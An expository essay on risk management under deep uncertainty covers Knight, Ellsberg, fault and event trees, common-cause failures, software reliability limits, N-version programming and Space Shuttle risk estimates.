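# Risk Management Under Deep Uncertainty

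## When is a risk deeply uncertain?

Risk management means finding out what harm an activity could cause, judging how likely and how bad that harm would be, and deciding what to do about it. Insurers, engineers and regulators built its standard methods around hazards with a long record, such as fire and machine failure. Some activities have no such record. Nobody can list everything that might go wrong, experts disagree about the odds of the outcomes they can name, and nobody is sure they could stop the harm once it starts. Decision analysts call such problems deeply uncertain. Long-range climate policy is a standard example, and many people would include advanced artificial intelligence.

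### Risk as a list of scenarios

A hazard is a source of potential harm, while a risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, illustrate the difference with the ocean. It is the same hazard for everyone, but the risk is large when crossing it in a rowboat and small when crossing it on the *Queen Elizabeth*. The liner acts as a safeguard, and better safeguards reduce the risk as far as one likes, though never to zero.

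To analyse a risk, on their account, is to answer three questions:

1. What can happen?
2. How likely is it?
3. If it does happen, what are the consequences?

The answers form a table with one row per scenario, and the risk is the whole table. Each row is a triplet (*s*, *p*, *x*), where *s* describes the scenario, *p* is its probability, and *x* measures the damage.

Many engineers use a simpler definition. TU Delft's textbook page *Definition of Risk* gives the common version, in which risk is the probability of an undesired event multiplied by its consequences, expressed in units such as euros per year. Kaplan and Garrick think this is misleading. For example, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a million deaths and one certain death every year both come to one expected death a year, but hardly anybody would treat them as the same problem. They prefer a curve that shows, for each level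 of damage, the probability of that much damage or more.

### From Knight to deep uncertainty

All of this assumes that somebody can fill in the probability column. Sixty years earlier, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) identified three sources for such numbers. The first is calculation. A perfect die has six equal faces, so the chance of each is one in six. The second is records of past cases. Nobody can calculate the chance of a house fire as they can for a die, but across many houses the share that burns is steady enough for an insurer to set a premium. Champagne makers likewise know what proportion of their bottles will burst, and they include the loss in the price, as they do the cost of labour.

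The remaining source is judgement. A manufacturer wondering whether to enlarge his factory cannot calculate the odds of success, and his situation is too unlike other people's for a table of past factory extensions to help much. He estimates the odds anyway, and probably also estimates how far to trust his estimate. Knight used "risk" only for measurable cases and "uncertainty" for unmeasurable ones, so a "deeply uncertain risk" would be a contradiction in his vocabulary. It is not one if risk means likelihood and severity, whether or not anyone can quantify them. Knight did not think the border between the two was sharp. He wrote that cases vary by degrees between a uniform group of insured lives and a wholly unique judgement, and that neither extreme ever quite occurs.

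The concept of deep uncertainty grew out of Knight's idea but is broader. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND study of long-term policy, uses the term when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the models that connect actions to outcomes, the probabilities of the key quantities in those models, or the value of the outcomes. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) reports a looser usage that also includes uncertainty about which actions are available, now or later.

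Two elements here, disagreement and doubt about the model itself, are not in Knight. A decision is deeply uncertain if the parties' numbers conflict, even when each party is quite sure of its own. To show doubt about the model, Lempert and colleagues describe World3, the computer model behind the 1972 study *Limits to Growth*, in which economic growth tends to outrun the Earth's resources until population and economy collapse. Economists objected that the model had no prices, so scarcity never led anyone to use less or find substitutes. Other critics thought its assumptions about technical progress were far too pessimistic. More accurate probabilities for the model's inputs would not have settled the dispute, because the critics rejected the equations. The forecasts also ran for up to a century, so nobody could check them against events in time to be useful.

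### How much of the table can anyone fill in?

We can order the cases by how much of Kaplan and Garrick's table an analyst can fill in. At one end, the analyst can fill in every column, as the champagne maker can.

Deep uncertainty can begin in the next kind of case, where the scenarios and the damage are reasonably clear but the probabilities are missing or there are several rival sets of them. Helgeson describes a stylised study of Boston's water supply. The modellers could work out which combinations of rainfall and temperature would allow the existing reservoirs to meet demand in at least 95 per cent of years, and which would not. Estimating how likely the climate is to become too dry to meet that standard is a separate and much harder problem.

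The most extreme case is ignorance, also called unknown unknowns, where whole scenarios are missing from the list. Kaplan and Garrick give an example, although they use it to make a different point. Somebody in Los Angeles put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. If asked beforehand whether reaching in for the post was risky, the man would have said no. His error was leaving the snake off his list of scenarios, rather than misjudging probabilities. The person who put the snake there knew about it, so ignorance, like risk, depends on the observer.

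Critics of the first big American reactor safety study said they were worried about the accidents nobody had thought of, not the ones on the list. Kaplan and Garrick reply that this objection applies just as well to whatever one would do instead of building reactors, so it cannot by itself favour either choice. That seems right, although the unlisted part of the risk may be much bigger for a new technology than for an old one. They also propose adding a row called "other" to the list of scenarios. They argue that its probability can be estimated from evidence like any other, because we always know that no such scenario has happened yet, since any that had would already have its own row. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives a figure.

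But that fills in only one cell of the row. Someone still has to enter an estimate of the damage, and it is hard to see how to measure the consequences of an event that nobody has described. If they enter a range of guesses there too, the result for a technology only a few years old will mostly reflect those guesses.

### The Bayesian objection

A more basic objection is that the probability column is never really blank. This objection relies on the distinction between chance variation ("aleatory" uncertainty) and lack of knowledge ("epistemic" uncertainty). A fair coin varies by chance, so even someone who knows everything relevant about it cannot predict the next toss. With a bent coin, nobody knows how often it lands heads either, but this second uncertainty shrinks with more tosses. Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for how often something would happen over many trials and "probability"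 for a person's degree of confidence. An analyst who is unsure about a frequency can then express that doubt as a probability curve over its possible values, and Kaplan and Garrick include uncertainty in their fuller definition of risk this way.

Deep uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge rather than from chance. A roulette player faces wild swings but no deep uncertainty, because the odds are known. The distinction isn't entirely clean, though. Knight pointed out that complete knowledge of how a die left the hand would presumably eliminate chance too, so in practice "chance" covers whatever nobody can find out.

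If probability is a degree of confidence, a shortage of data is no reason to go without one. The philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and the statistician Leonard Savage in the 1950s showed how to infer a person's confidence from their choices. Suppose a woman says she has no idea how likely it is that a certain dam will fail within fifty years. She can choose between two bets with the same prize. She wins the first if the dam fails, and the second if she draws a coupon numbered *n* or lower from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. With *n* at 1 she may prefer to bet on the dam, and with *n* at 900 she will surely prefer the basket. Somewhere in between she will have no preference. If that happens at 40, her probability for the failure is 0.04, even though she says she has no idea. Savage proved that anyone whose choices obey a short list of consistency conditions behaves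 as if weighing outcomes by a single set of probabilities. Since everyone has to act, and doing nothing is also an act, "unmeasurable" uncertainty would, on this view, be uncertainty that nobody has measured yet.

Even Knight admitted that a man who knows an urn holds red and black balls, but not how many of each, would have to treat the two colours as equally likely if forced to bet.

### Ellsberg's urn

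Daniel Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, replied with an urn of his own. It holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in a proportion nobody reveals. Someone will draw one ball, and there are four bets on its colour:

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B: black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
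| C: red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D: black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People choose between A and B, and then between C and D. They often choose A and then D, because the odds of those bets are known. A wins on exactly 30 of the 90 balls, while B could win on anywhere from 0 to 60. D wins on exactly 60, while C could win on anywhere from 30 to 90.

No probabilities *r*, *b* and *y* for red, black and yellow fit these choices. Every bet pays $100 or nothing, so a person who goes by probabilities takes the bet more likely to win, however much $100 means to her. Choosing A over B therefore requires *r* > *b*. Choosing D over C requires *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, and subtracting *y* from both sides gives *b* > *r*, which contradicts the first inequality. The contradiction does not depend on *r* being one third.

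So for people who choose like this, the coupon method does not uncover a hidden probability, because no single one lies behind the choices. Ellsberg did not put the pattern down to carelessness. In his account many reasonable people neither follow Savage's conditions nor wish to, and they are orderly enough about it that a simple rule describes what they do. Helgeson lists a family of later theories that represent a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions instead of one. For the urn, the set would let black range from zero to two thirds, and A and D are then the two bets whose chances the bettor knows. (Decision theorists call the preference for known chances "ambiguity aversion". Writers on risk policy tend to use "ambiguity" for something else, namely disagreement over what counts as harm or what the evidence means.)

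A committed Bayesian can accept all of this as psychology and still call the choices irrational. Within each pair, yellow pays the same on both bets, nothing in the first pair and $100 in the second, so it gives no reason to prefer either bet. Without yellow, the two pairs are identical, because A is the same as C and B is the same as D. Someone who picks A and then D has changed her preference because of a payoff that is the same whichever bet she picks.

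These preferences can cost her money. Suppose she holds B and C on the same draw. Exactly one of them wins whatever colour is drawn, so together they pay a certain $100. She prefers A to B and D to C, so she pays a dollar to swap B for A and another dollar to swap C for D. A and D together also pay a certain $100, so she has spent two dollars to end up with the same payoff. A defender of Ellsberg's choosers will answer that she would notice this if she considered the bets together, and would refuse the second swap. Perhaps she would, but then the amount she will pay for a bet depends on what else she holds, and many Bayesians object to that too.

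Ellsberg seems to have refuted the claim that betting always reveals a probability, but not the claim that a rational person ought to have one. The second claim matters less for deep uncertainty than one might expect. Savage's theorem is about one person choosing from a finished table of actions, possible states of the world and consequences. Helgeson stresses that the standard theory, and most of the theories meant to loosen it, assume somebody has already listed these. The coupon method can give a probability for the dam, but it could not have got one from the man for the snake, since nobody offers bets on events that nobody has thought of.

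Bayes' theorem also does not address disagreement between people. Kaplan and Garrick, following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, held that rational observers with the same evidence must reach the same probabilities. Lempert and colleagues expect that in long-term policy debates the data will fit many futures, everyone will see which assumptions favour which policy, and each side will pick the probabilities that suit it. They accept that science can sometimes resolve such disagreements, as it might for a physical quantity like the climate's sensitivity to greenhouse gases. They don't expect it to do so for the chance that new technology will make cutting emissions much cheaper. Even if everyone in that debate applies Bayes' theorem correctly, they will still have no agreed probability to plan with.

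### Prediction is one thing and control another

A risk can be predictable without being controllable, or the reverse. *It is time for the world to embrace uncertainty*, an essay by Scoones that borrows its distinctions from the policy scholar Andy Stirling, rightly criticises planners for assuming that the future can be "predicted, managed and controlled", but that phrase combines two separate assumptions.

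| | Someone can prevent the harm, or stop it early | Nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictable** | Brake pads wear thin, and a mechanic replaces them | A family's dog grows old and dies |
| **Unpredictable** | A kettle short-circuits, and the circuit breaker cuts the current | A private message leaks and spreads, and nobody can call back the copies |

The dog's owners know roughly what will happen and when, so they can prepare for it, but they cannot prevent it. In the kettle example, no one in the house could have predicted which appliance would fail, or on what day, but they did not need to know this to prevent harm. Lempert and colleagues build this distinction between prediction and control into their method by keeping one list of the actions decision-makers can take and another of the factors outside their control that may decide whether a strategy works.

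The kind of control used for the kettle still requires some knowledge. The breaker works because an engineer knew which currents are dangerous, even without knowing what would cause them, and because it can act before the wire overheats. Some safeguards require less knowledge. Lifeboats are useful whatever has holed the ship, provided it sinks slowly enough for people to board them.

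## How does engineering manage faults it can identify?

Most engineering deals with hazards that somebody can name in advance, and two international standards describe the usual routine for handling them. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), better known as ISO 31000, is meant for any organisation and any kind of risk. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), or Guide 51, is meant for people who write safety standards for products. (ISO is the International Organization for Standardization, and the IEC is its counterpart for electrical engineering.)

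ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad, so a company may treat a risk by insuring against it, or even take on more of it to pursue an opportunity. Guide 51 defines risk by the likelihood and severity of harm, which insurance does not reduce. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) prefer Guide 51 where safety is at stake, and they do not count passing a risk to somebody else as mitigation.

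### The standard cycle

Suppose that some engineers are responsible for a warehouse full of solvent-based paint. Merging the two standards, they would go through these steps:

1. Set the scope. They decide which building they are assessing, who uses it and what for. They include misuse that anyone could foresee, such as staff propping a fire door open on a hot day. They also decide how much risk they will accept.
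2. Identify the hazards, including those that arise only during installation, maintenance or demolition. Solvent vapour is one, and old wiring is another.
3. Analyse each risk. How bad could the harm be, and how likely is it? The likelihood depends on how often people are near the hazard, how often something goes wrong, and whether they can escape or limit the harm when it does.
4. Evaluate the results against the criteria from step 1.
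5. Reduce any risk that is too high.
6. Repeat. The remaining risk may still be too high, and a safeguard can create a new risk. Water from the sprinklers might wash solvent into a river, for example.

For step 5, ISO/IEC give an order of priority. The best option is to change the design to remove or reduce the hazard, in this case by stocking water-based paint. Guards and protective devices such as sprinklers come next, and warnings to users come last. Design changes come first because a harmless design tends to stay harmless, whereas guards break, people bypass them, and not everybody reads warnings.

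Only half of the comparison in step 4 is technical. ISO/IEC define tolerable risk as the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of their society. Engineers can estimate how often the warehouse will burn down, but they cannot calculate what frequency is tolerable.

Everything after step 2 also depends on the list of hazards. Guide 51 defines "safe" as protected from *recognised* hazards that are likely to cause harm. By this definition, the man with the rattlesnake in his mailbox was safe. The guide recommends "protective helmet" over "safety helmet" because buyers might take "safety" as a promise of no risk. ISO 31000 covers uncertainty a little more. It acknowledges that highly uncertain events can be difficult to quantify and suggests combining several techniques. Its options for treating a risk also include not starting the activity.

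### Failure modes, fault trees and event trees

Steps 2 and 3 need methods for working out how things can go wrong. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reviews the classic methods, three of which are useful for the warehouse.

In failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, engineers go through a system part by part. For each part they ask how it could fail, what would cause that, what would happen next and what they could do about it. Part of the table for the sprinklers might look like this:

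| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump A | Does not start | Pump B has to supply all the water | Start it every week as a test |
| Sprinkler head | Dried paint blocks it | One corner gets no water | Inspect it every year |
| Alarm bell | Stays silent | Staff leave late | Add a second bell |

An extended version, FMECA, ranks the rows. Engineers score each failure for severity, likelihood and how hard it is to detect, and usually multiply the scores into a "risk priority number". Multiplying the scores has the same problem that Kaplan and Garrick saw in multiplying probability by damage.

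FMEA is also weak on combinations of failures. When two pumps back each other up, the failure of either one looks minor in the table because the other is there. A fault tree handles combinations better. The analyst starts from one unwanted event and works backwards to its causes, joining them with AND where all of them must happen and OR where any one is enough.

Take "neither pump delivers water" as the unwanted event, and suppose that each pump fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, the tree is a single AND, and the analyst multiplies:

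0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or once in a million demands.

An event tree works in the other direction. The analyst starts from one event, such as a fire, and follows what happens next, adding a branch wherever a safeguard may work or fail. Suppose that a warehouse catches fire once in ten years. If the pumps work, the damage is small. If they fail, which has a probability of 0.000001, the warehouse burns down unless the fire brigade arrives in time. Suppose the brigade does so in half of these cases. The probability that the warehouse burns down is then 0.1 × 0.000001 × 0.5 per year, or once in 20 million years.

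As Touzet and colleagues describe, analysts often combine the two methods. An event tree supplies the sequence of events, and a fault tree supplies the probability that a particular safeguard in that sequence fails. Each path through the event tree gives one row of Kaplan and Garrick's table. This combination is the core of probabilistic risk assessment in nuclear power and other industries. Despite its neat calculations, probabilistic risk assessment has a mixed record for rare disasters.

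### Shared causes

An estimate that both pumps will fail together only once in 20 million years is suspect. The pumps share a room, a technician and an electricity supply, so something that stops one may well stop both.

Suppose that 5 per cent of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both pumps. That shared cause occurs on 5 in 100,000 demands. The other 95 per cent of each pump's failures are still independent. The tree now has two branches:

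- Neither pump delivers water if **either** of these happens:
  - a shared cause disables both pumps (0.00005), **or**
  - pump A fails for a reason of its own (0.00095) **and** so does pump B (0.00095).

The probability of the second branch is 0.00095 × 0.00095, or about 0.0000009. Because the events joined by the OR are rare, the analyst can add the probabilities of the two branches, which gives about 0.000051. Both pumps therefore fail on roughly 5 in 100,000 demands, about fifty times as often as before. In the event tree, the warehouse now burns down about once in 400,000 years instead of once in 20 million.

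The shared cause accounts for about 98 per cent of that probability, so engineers should spend their money on guarding against it. A third pump of the same kind in the same room would remove less than 2 per cent of the risk, because the shared cause would stop it too. If the failures were independent, that pump would make total failure a thousand times rarer. A diesel pump in another building would reduce the risk far more than a third pump of the same kind.

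Redundant systems have failed in practice because a single cause affected all the redundant parts. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

The weak point of the calculation is the 5 per cent. Engineers can take such a figure from records of past failures if the equipment is common, but for new equipment they have to guess. In this calculation, the answer is almost directly proportional to that guess. The tree may also leave out a shared cause. An earthquake could stop both pumps and block the road, and one in two would then greatly overestimate the fire brigade's chance.

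### Software faults and integrity levels

Now suppose a small computer starts the pumps, and the engineers install a second, identical one in case it breaks. The second computer protects the warehouse against a burnt-out chip, but it adds no protection against a mistake in the program. Both computers run the same program on the same inputs, so they share 100 per cent of their design faults and will make the same errors.

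Engineers call such mistakes systematic faults. A bearing wears out at a time nobody can predict exactly, and replacing it solves the problem. Programs don't wear out, so a fault in one has been there since its author finished it, and a fresh copy will have the same fault.

Knight and Leveson describe a program that processed three points, each with an x and a y coordinate. In one line the programmer typed *y[i]* instead of *y[j]*, which combined the x of the second point with the y of the first. The program gave wrong answers on 1,297 of a million random inputs. It would fail on the same inputs if someone ran them again, so any apparent randomness in its failures comes from the inputs. The fault had survived an acceptance test of 200 random cases. A program that fails at that rate passes such a test about three times in four.

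This makes it hard to set a standard for safety software. The main international one is IEC 61508, which covers electronic and programmable safety systems. It has four safety integrity levels, and for a system that has to act only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, they are:

| Level | Chance of dangerous failure when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
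| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

The required level follows from the risk analysis. Suppose a pressure vessel would burst once in ten years without a shutdown system, and its owners will tolerate one burst in 20,000 years. The shutdown system then has to cut the risk by a factor of 2,000, so it may fail on at most 1 demand in 2,000, which is level 3. For systems that work continuously, the limits are per hour, and level 4 means less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours.

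For random hardware failures, engineers can calculate whether a design meets the target. For software, IEC 61508 instead prescribes how people should develop it, with stricter methods of design, review and testing at higher safety integrity levels. This approach has a good reason behind it, which Butler and Finelli give in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that no feasible amount of testing could confirm failure rates as low as life-critical software needs. A level 4 program is therefore one developed using the methods prescribed for level 4. It seems reasonable to expect fewer faults in such a program, though how many fewer is a matter of judgement.

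### From crash to repair

Once somebody notices that a program has failed, engineers usually reproduce the failure, find the fault in the code, fix it, test the program again, and then change something so that the same kind of fault cannot return.

Reproducing the failure can be the hardest part. In another of Knight and Leveson's programs, the programmer forgot to assign a result on one path through a function, so the function returned whatever value was already in that memory location, which was only sometimes acceptable. The fault was systematic like any other, but it was triggered partly by the contents of memory, so the programmer could not tell from the input alone whether the program would fail.

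The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 shows the whole procedure on a large scale. CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, watches for attacks on customers' computers and regularly receives small files that describe what to look for. In February 2024 the company added a new type of description. According to SC Magazine's *Massive CrowdStrike outage caused by an out-of-bounds memory error*, the new type had 21 fields, but the code meant to fill them supplied only 20 values.

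For months this did no harm. The updates CrowdStrike sent out in April accepted any value in the 21st field, so they performed as expected, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub*. One of the July updates required a particular value there, so Falcon looked for a 21st value in a list of 20, read memory beyond the end of the list, and crashed Windows. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million computers went into a loop of crashing and restarting. A hospital's spare computer would have crashed too if it ran the same software.

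The failure was easy to reproduce because a computer with the new file crashed the next time Windows sent Falcon the kind of notification that the file described. The crash led engineers to the mismatch between the 21 values expected and the 20 supplied. The Hacker News (2024) reports that CrowdStrike made the code supply the missing value, added a check on the number of fields when engineers build the program, and added another check that stops the running program from reading past the end of the list. Any retest had to try the 21st field with something other than "accept whatever is there". According to SC Magazine, the original tests had used only that setting.

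CrowdStrike's claim that this scenario cannot happen again is believable because it is narrow. The run-time check is the more valuable repair because it blocks any read past the end of that list, including one caused by a mistake nobody has made yet, much as a circuit breaker works whichever appliance has failed. It does not protect against other kinds of mistake. CrowdStrike made these repairs only after the damage, and learning from failures in this way works only if people can recover from the first one. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), about 99 per cent of the Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crash.

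### Do independently written programs fail independently?

Copies of a program share every fault in its code, so one remedy is to have several people write the program separately, run all the versions at once and use the majority result. Engineers call this N-version programming. In theory, three versions that each fail on one input in 1,000 would produce a wrong majority on only about three inputs in a million, provided that they fail independently.

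Knight and Leveson tested that condition. They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for part of a simple anti-missile system. The program had to examine radar echoes, check 15 mostly geometrical conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each finished program had to pass 200 random tests, which differed for each student so that they would not filter out the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the output with that of a heavily tested reference program.

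The programs were good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. To see how often they ought to coincide by chance, the researchers took each program's own failure rate, *p*₁ to *p*₂₇. If failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on a given input is

*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇).

The chance that exactly one program fails, *P*₁, is the sum of 27 products, each giving the chance that a particular program fails and the other 26 do not. If *P*₀ is the chance that none fails, the chance that two or more fail together is 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts this at about 127 cases over a million inputs. The actual number was 1,255, roughly 100 standard deviations above the calculated figure. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

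The students had found the same things difficult rather than copied from each other, since in the first analysis every shared fault turned up at both universities. One condition required the program to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which it could do by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the second case. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. If the failures had been independent, the expected overlap would have been less than a hundredth of one case.

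The experiment used students, not professional programmers, and a single small problem. Shape of Code notes that later experiments found much lower error rates. But lower error rates don't make the remaining errors independent, and the most experienced real-time programmer in the original group also produced several faults that others shared. Knight and Leveson concluded that separately written versions may still help, but that nobody should calculate their reliability as though they failed independently.

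A recent rerun, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), supports both points. It gave the old specification to AI coding agents, using 23 language models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more of these 48 programs failed on the same input 429 times, against an expected 115. Many of them had made the same geometry mistake. They had to find the smallest circle containing three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is far too big when the points are nearly in line.

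The researchers then tried every trio of programs with a majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, which they regard as strong evidence for the method. That seems a little generous, because one very bad program produced more than half of all the failures, and without it the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting works very well when only one program in the trio is bad. The worst trios still failed 419 times, because when two of the three programs make the same mistake, the majority answer is wrong.

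### Seven assumptions

These methods have made many machines much safer, and most of their failures happened because something the engineers took for granted did not hold. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, suspect that fault trees and event trees alone are too simple for catastrophic risks from AI. Whether that is right depends largely on how many of the following assumptions still hold for those risks.

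1. A specification exists. Knight and Leveson could count failures only because a document settled what the right answer was.
2. The system divides into parts. An FMEA has one row per part, so somebody must be able to say what the parts are and what each of them does.
3. Its behaviour is stable. The pump that passed its test on Monday is, apart from a little wear, the same pump on Friday.
4. Tests resemble use. CrowdStrike's tests did not, in one field out of 21.
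5. People can locate a fault and correct it. This was a matter of one letter for the student who typed *i* instead of *j*, and the correction did not disturb the rest of the program.
6. Analysts can model the dependence between failures. They need to know that the pumps have a shared cause of failure, and roughly whether it accounts for 5 per cent of failures or 50.
7. The system does not react to being tested. A pump runs the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. Volkswagen's diesel cars did not: until regulators exposed the trick in 2015, their software detected emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only while a test was running.

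## Why are tests and probability estimates weak evidence about rare disasters?

Suppose all seven assumptions hold for the program that flies an airliner. It has a clear specification, nobody changes it, and the tests match real flights exactly. Engineers still could not run it long enough to show that it is as safe as it has to be.

The usual requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Such a strict limit makes sense for a whole fleet. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation for a system that only just meets the requirement. If 1,000 aircraft carry it for 30 years, there is about a one in ten chance of at least one catastrophic failure, and each aircraft probably has many such systems.

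### How long would the test have to run?

Let *λ* be the program's failure rate per hour, and assume that it is constant. The chance of running for *t* hours without a failure is then *e*^(−*λt*). A program with a high failure rate might pass a short test by luck. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below some limit, engineers need a test so long that a program failing at exactly that limit would pass it only 5 per cent of the time:

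*e*^(−*λt*) = 0.05, so *t* = ln 20 / *λ*, or about 3 / *λ*.

For a limit of one failure per billion hours, *t* is 3 billion hours (about 340,000 years), and the program must run that long without failing.

Engineers can divide the test hours among several copies of the system. Ten thousand copies would finish in 34 years, but Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, say that testers can rarely afford more than ten. Simulation is cheaper, and Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), accept that fast computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulator is faithful and whether the method for judging the system's outputs is always right.

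The limit is also less severe for systems that receive inputs infrequently. A flight-control program receives ten or more inputs a second, so billions of hours include an enormous number of inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program received one input a day and engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second, testing would take about 16 months.

### Does a Bayesian need less testing?

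A Bayesian can ask directly how long the program will keep working, given that it has worked so far. Littlewood and Strigini start from a flat prior, which treats every failure rate as equally plausible. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, Bayes' theorem gives each rate *λ* a weight of *t*₀*e*^(−*λt*₀). Averaging the chance of survival over all the rates gives

*P*(no failure in the next *t* hours) = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

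If a system has run without failure for some period, its chance of running equally long again without failure is one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore give only an even chance of another thousand, and about one chance in a thousand of another million.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic, since engineers usually have some reason to trust their work. So they also calculate how much trust a developer would need before testing. In one of their examples, a developer wants to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that the program has an even chance of lasting a million. He must have given it a 45.8 per cent chance before the test began, so the test raised his confidence by about four percentage points.

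A developer might argue that his method has always worked before. If *n* earlier programs all met the requirement, and he knew nothing about the method beforehand, the chance that the next one will meet it is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). After five successes that is six in seven, which is low for airliner software. He would also need to know that the first five programs met the requirement, and testing could not have shown him that.

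Finding and fixing bugs along the way does not shorten the test enough. Testers find the frequent failures first, which leaves the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the early debugging of six programs and estimated that finding the last fault that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the engineers would have to test again.

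### Why redundancy does not escape the limit

Three moderately reliable programs can each be tested in a reasonable time, but the results are enough to calculate the reliability of a majority vote only if we know how often the programs fail together. In Butler and Finelli's example, three versions run once a second and each fails on one execution in a million. If they fail independently, two or more will fail together about once in 90 million hours. If they don't, that could happen anywhere from never to about once in 90 hours.

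Knight and Leveson had already shown that independence is a bad assumption, so one might hope to measure the dependence instead and correct for it. For any two versions A and B,

*P*(both fail) = *P*(A fails) × *P*(B fails) + *D*,

where *D* is the extra probability that comes from failing on the same inputs. A feasible test can measure the first two probabilities on the right, but not a very small *D*. The vote goes wrong whenever two versions fail together, so the system fails at least as often as any pair does. To show that it fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers have to show the same for every pair, and that again takes about 3 billion hours.

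A shorter test can be badly misleading. In another of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and a pair fails together once in 10 million. A hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of about 300. Knight and Leveson could observe joint failures in their experiment because the student programs failed often enough. For much better programs, an experiment of feasible length could not establish that failures were independent, though it might reveal a gross dependence.

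Butler and Finelli considered two solutions, lowering the reliability requirement or no longer asking for experimental proof, and liked neither. British nuclear guidance at the time used a version of the first. Designers could not assume that safety software would fail on fewer than one demand in 10,000, so those who needed greater reliability had to add separate protection. Aviation authorities chose the second, keeping the very low failure rate as an aim but judging software by its development process. Yet in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini noted that a proposed British reactor needed a protection system a hundred times more reliable than the one for Sizewell B two decades earlier.

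### The Space Shuttle

Probabilistic risk assessment uses fault trees and event trees to calculate a system's risk from the failure rates of its parts, without testing the whole system. Analysts can judge the results by comparing them with what happened.

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated, wrote an appendix to its report titled *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

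NASA eventually flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two, *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*, a rate of about 1 in 68. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of two or more losses would have been about 39 per cent. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000, that chance would have been less than one in a million.

The managers had not used probabilistic risk assessment to reach their figure, so the method can't fairly be blamed for it. NASA officials wrote in a February 1985 document, which Feynman quotes, that crewed programmes relied on "engineering judgment" instead of numerical probability. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) argues that NASA's resistance to probabilistic analysis contributed to the accident. The engineers also disagreed with each other about the main engines' chance of failure, which those at NASA's Marshall centre estimated at 1 in 300 and those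 at the manufacturer at 1 in 10,000.

Other people did try to calculate the risk. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, list their results:

| Date | Basis | Chance of losing the crew, per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | A similar approach, with more use of failure data | About 1 in 35 |
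| 1995 | Probabilistic risk assessment of part of the system | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | A similar assessment, unpublished | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010 | Full probabilistic risk assessments | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |

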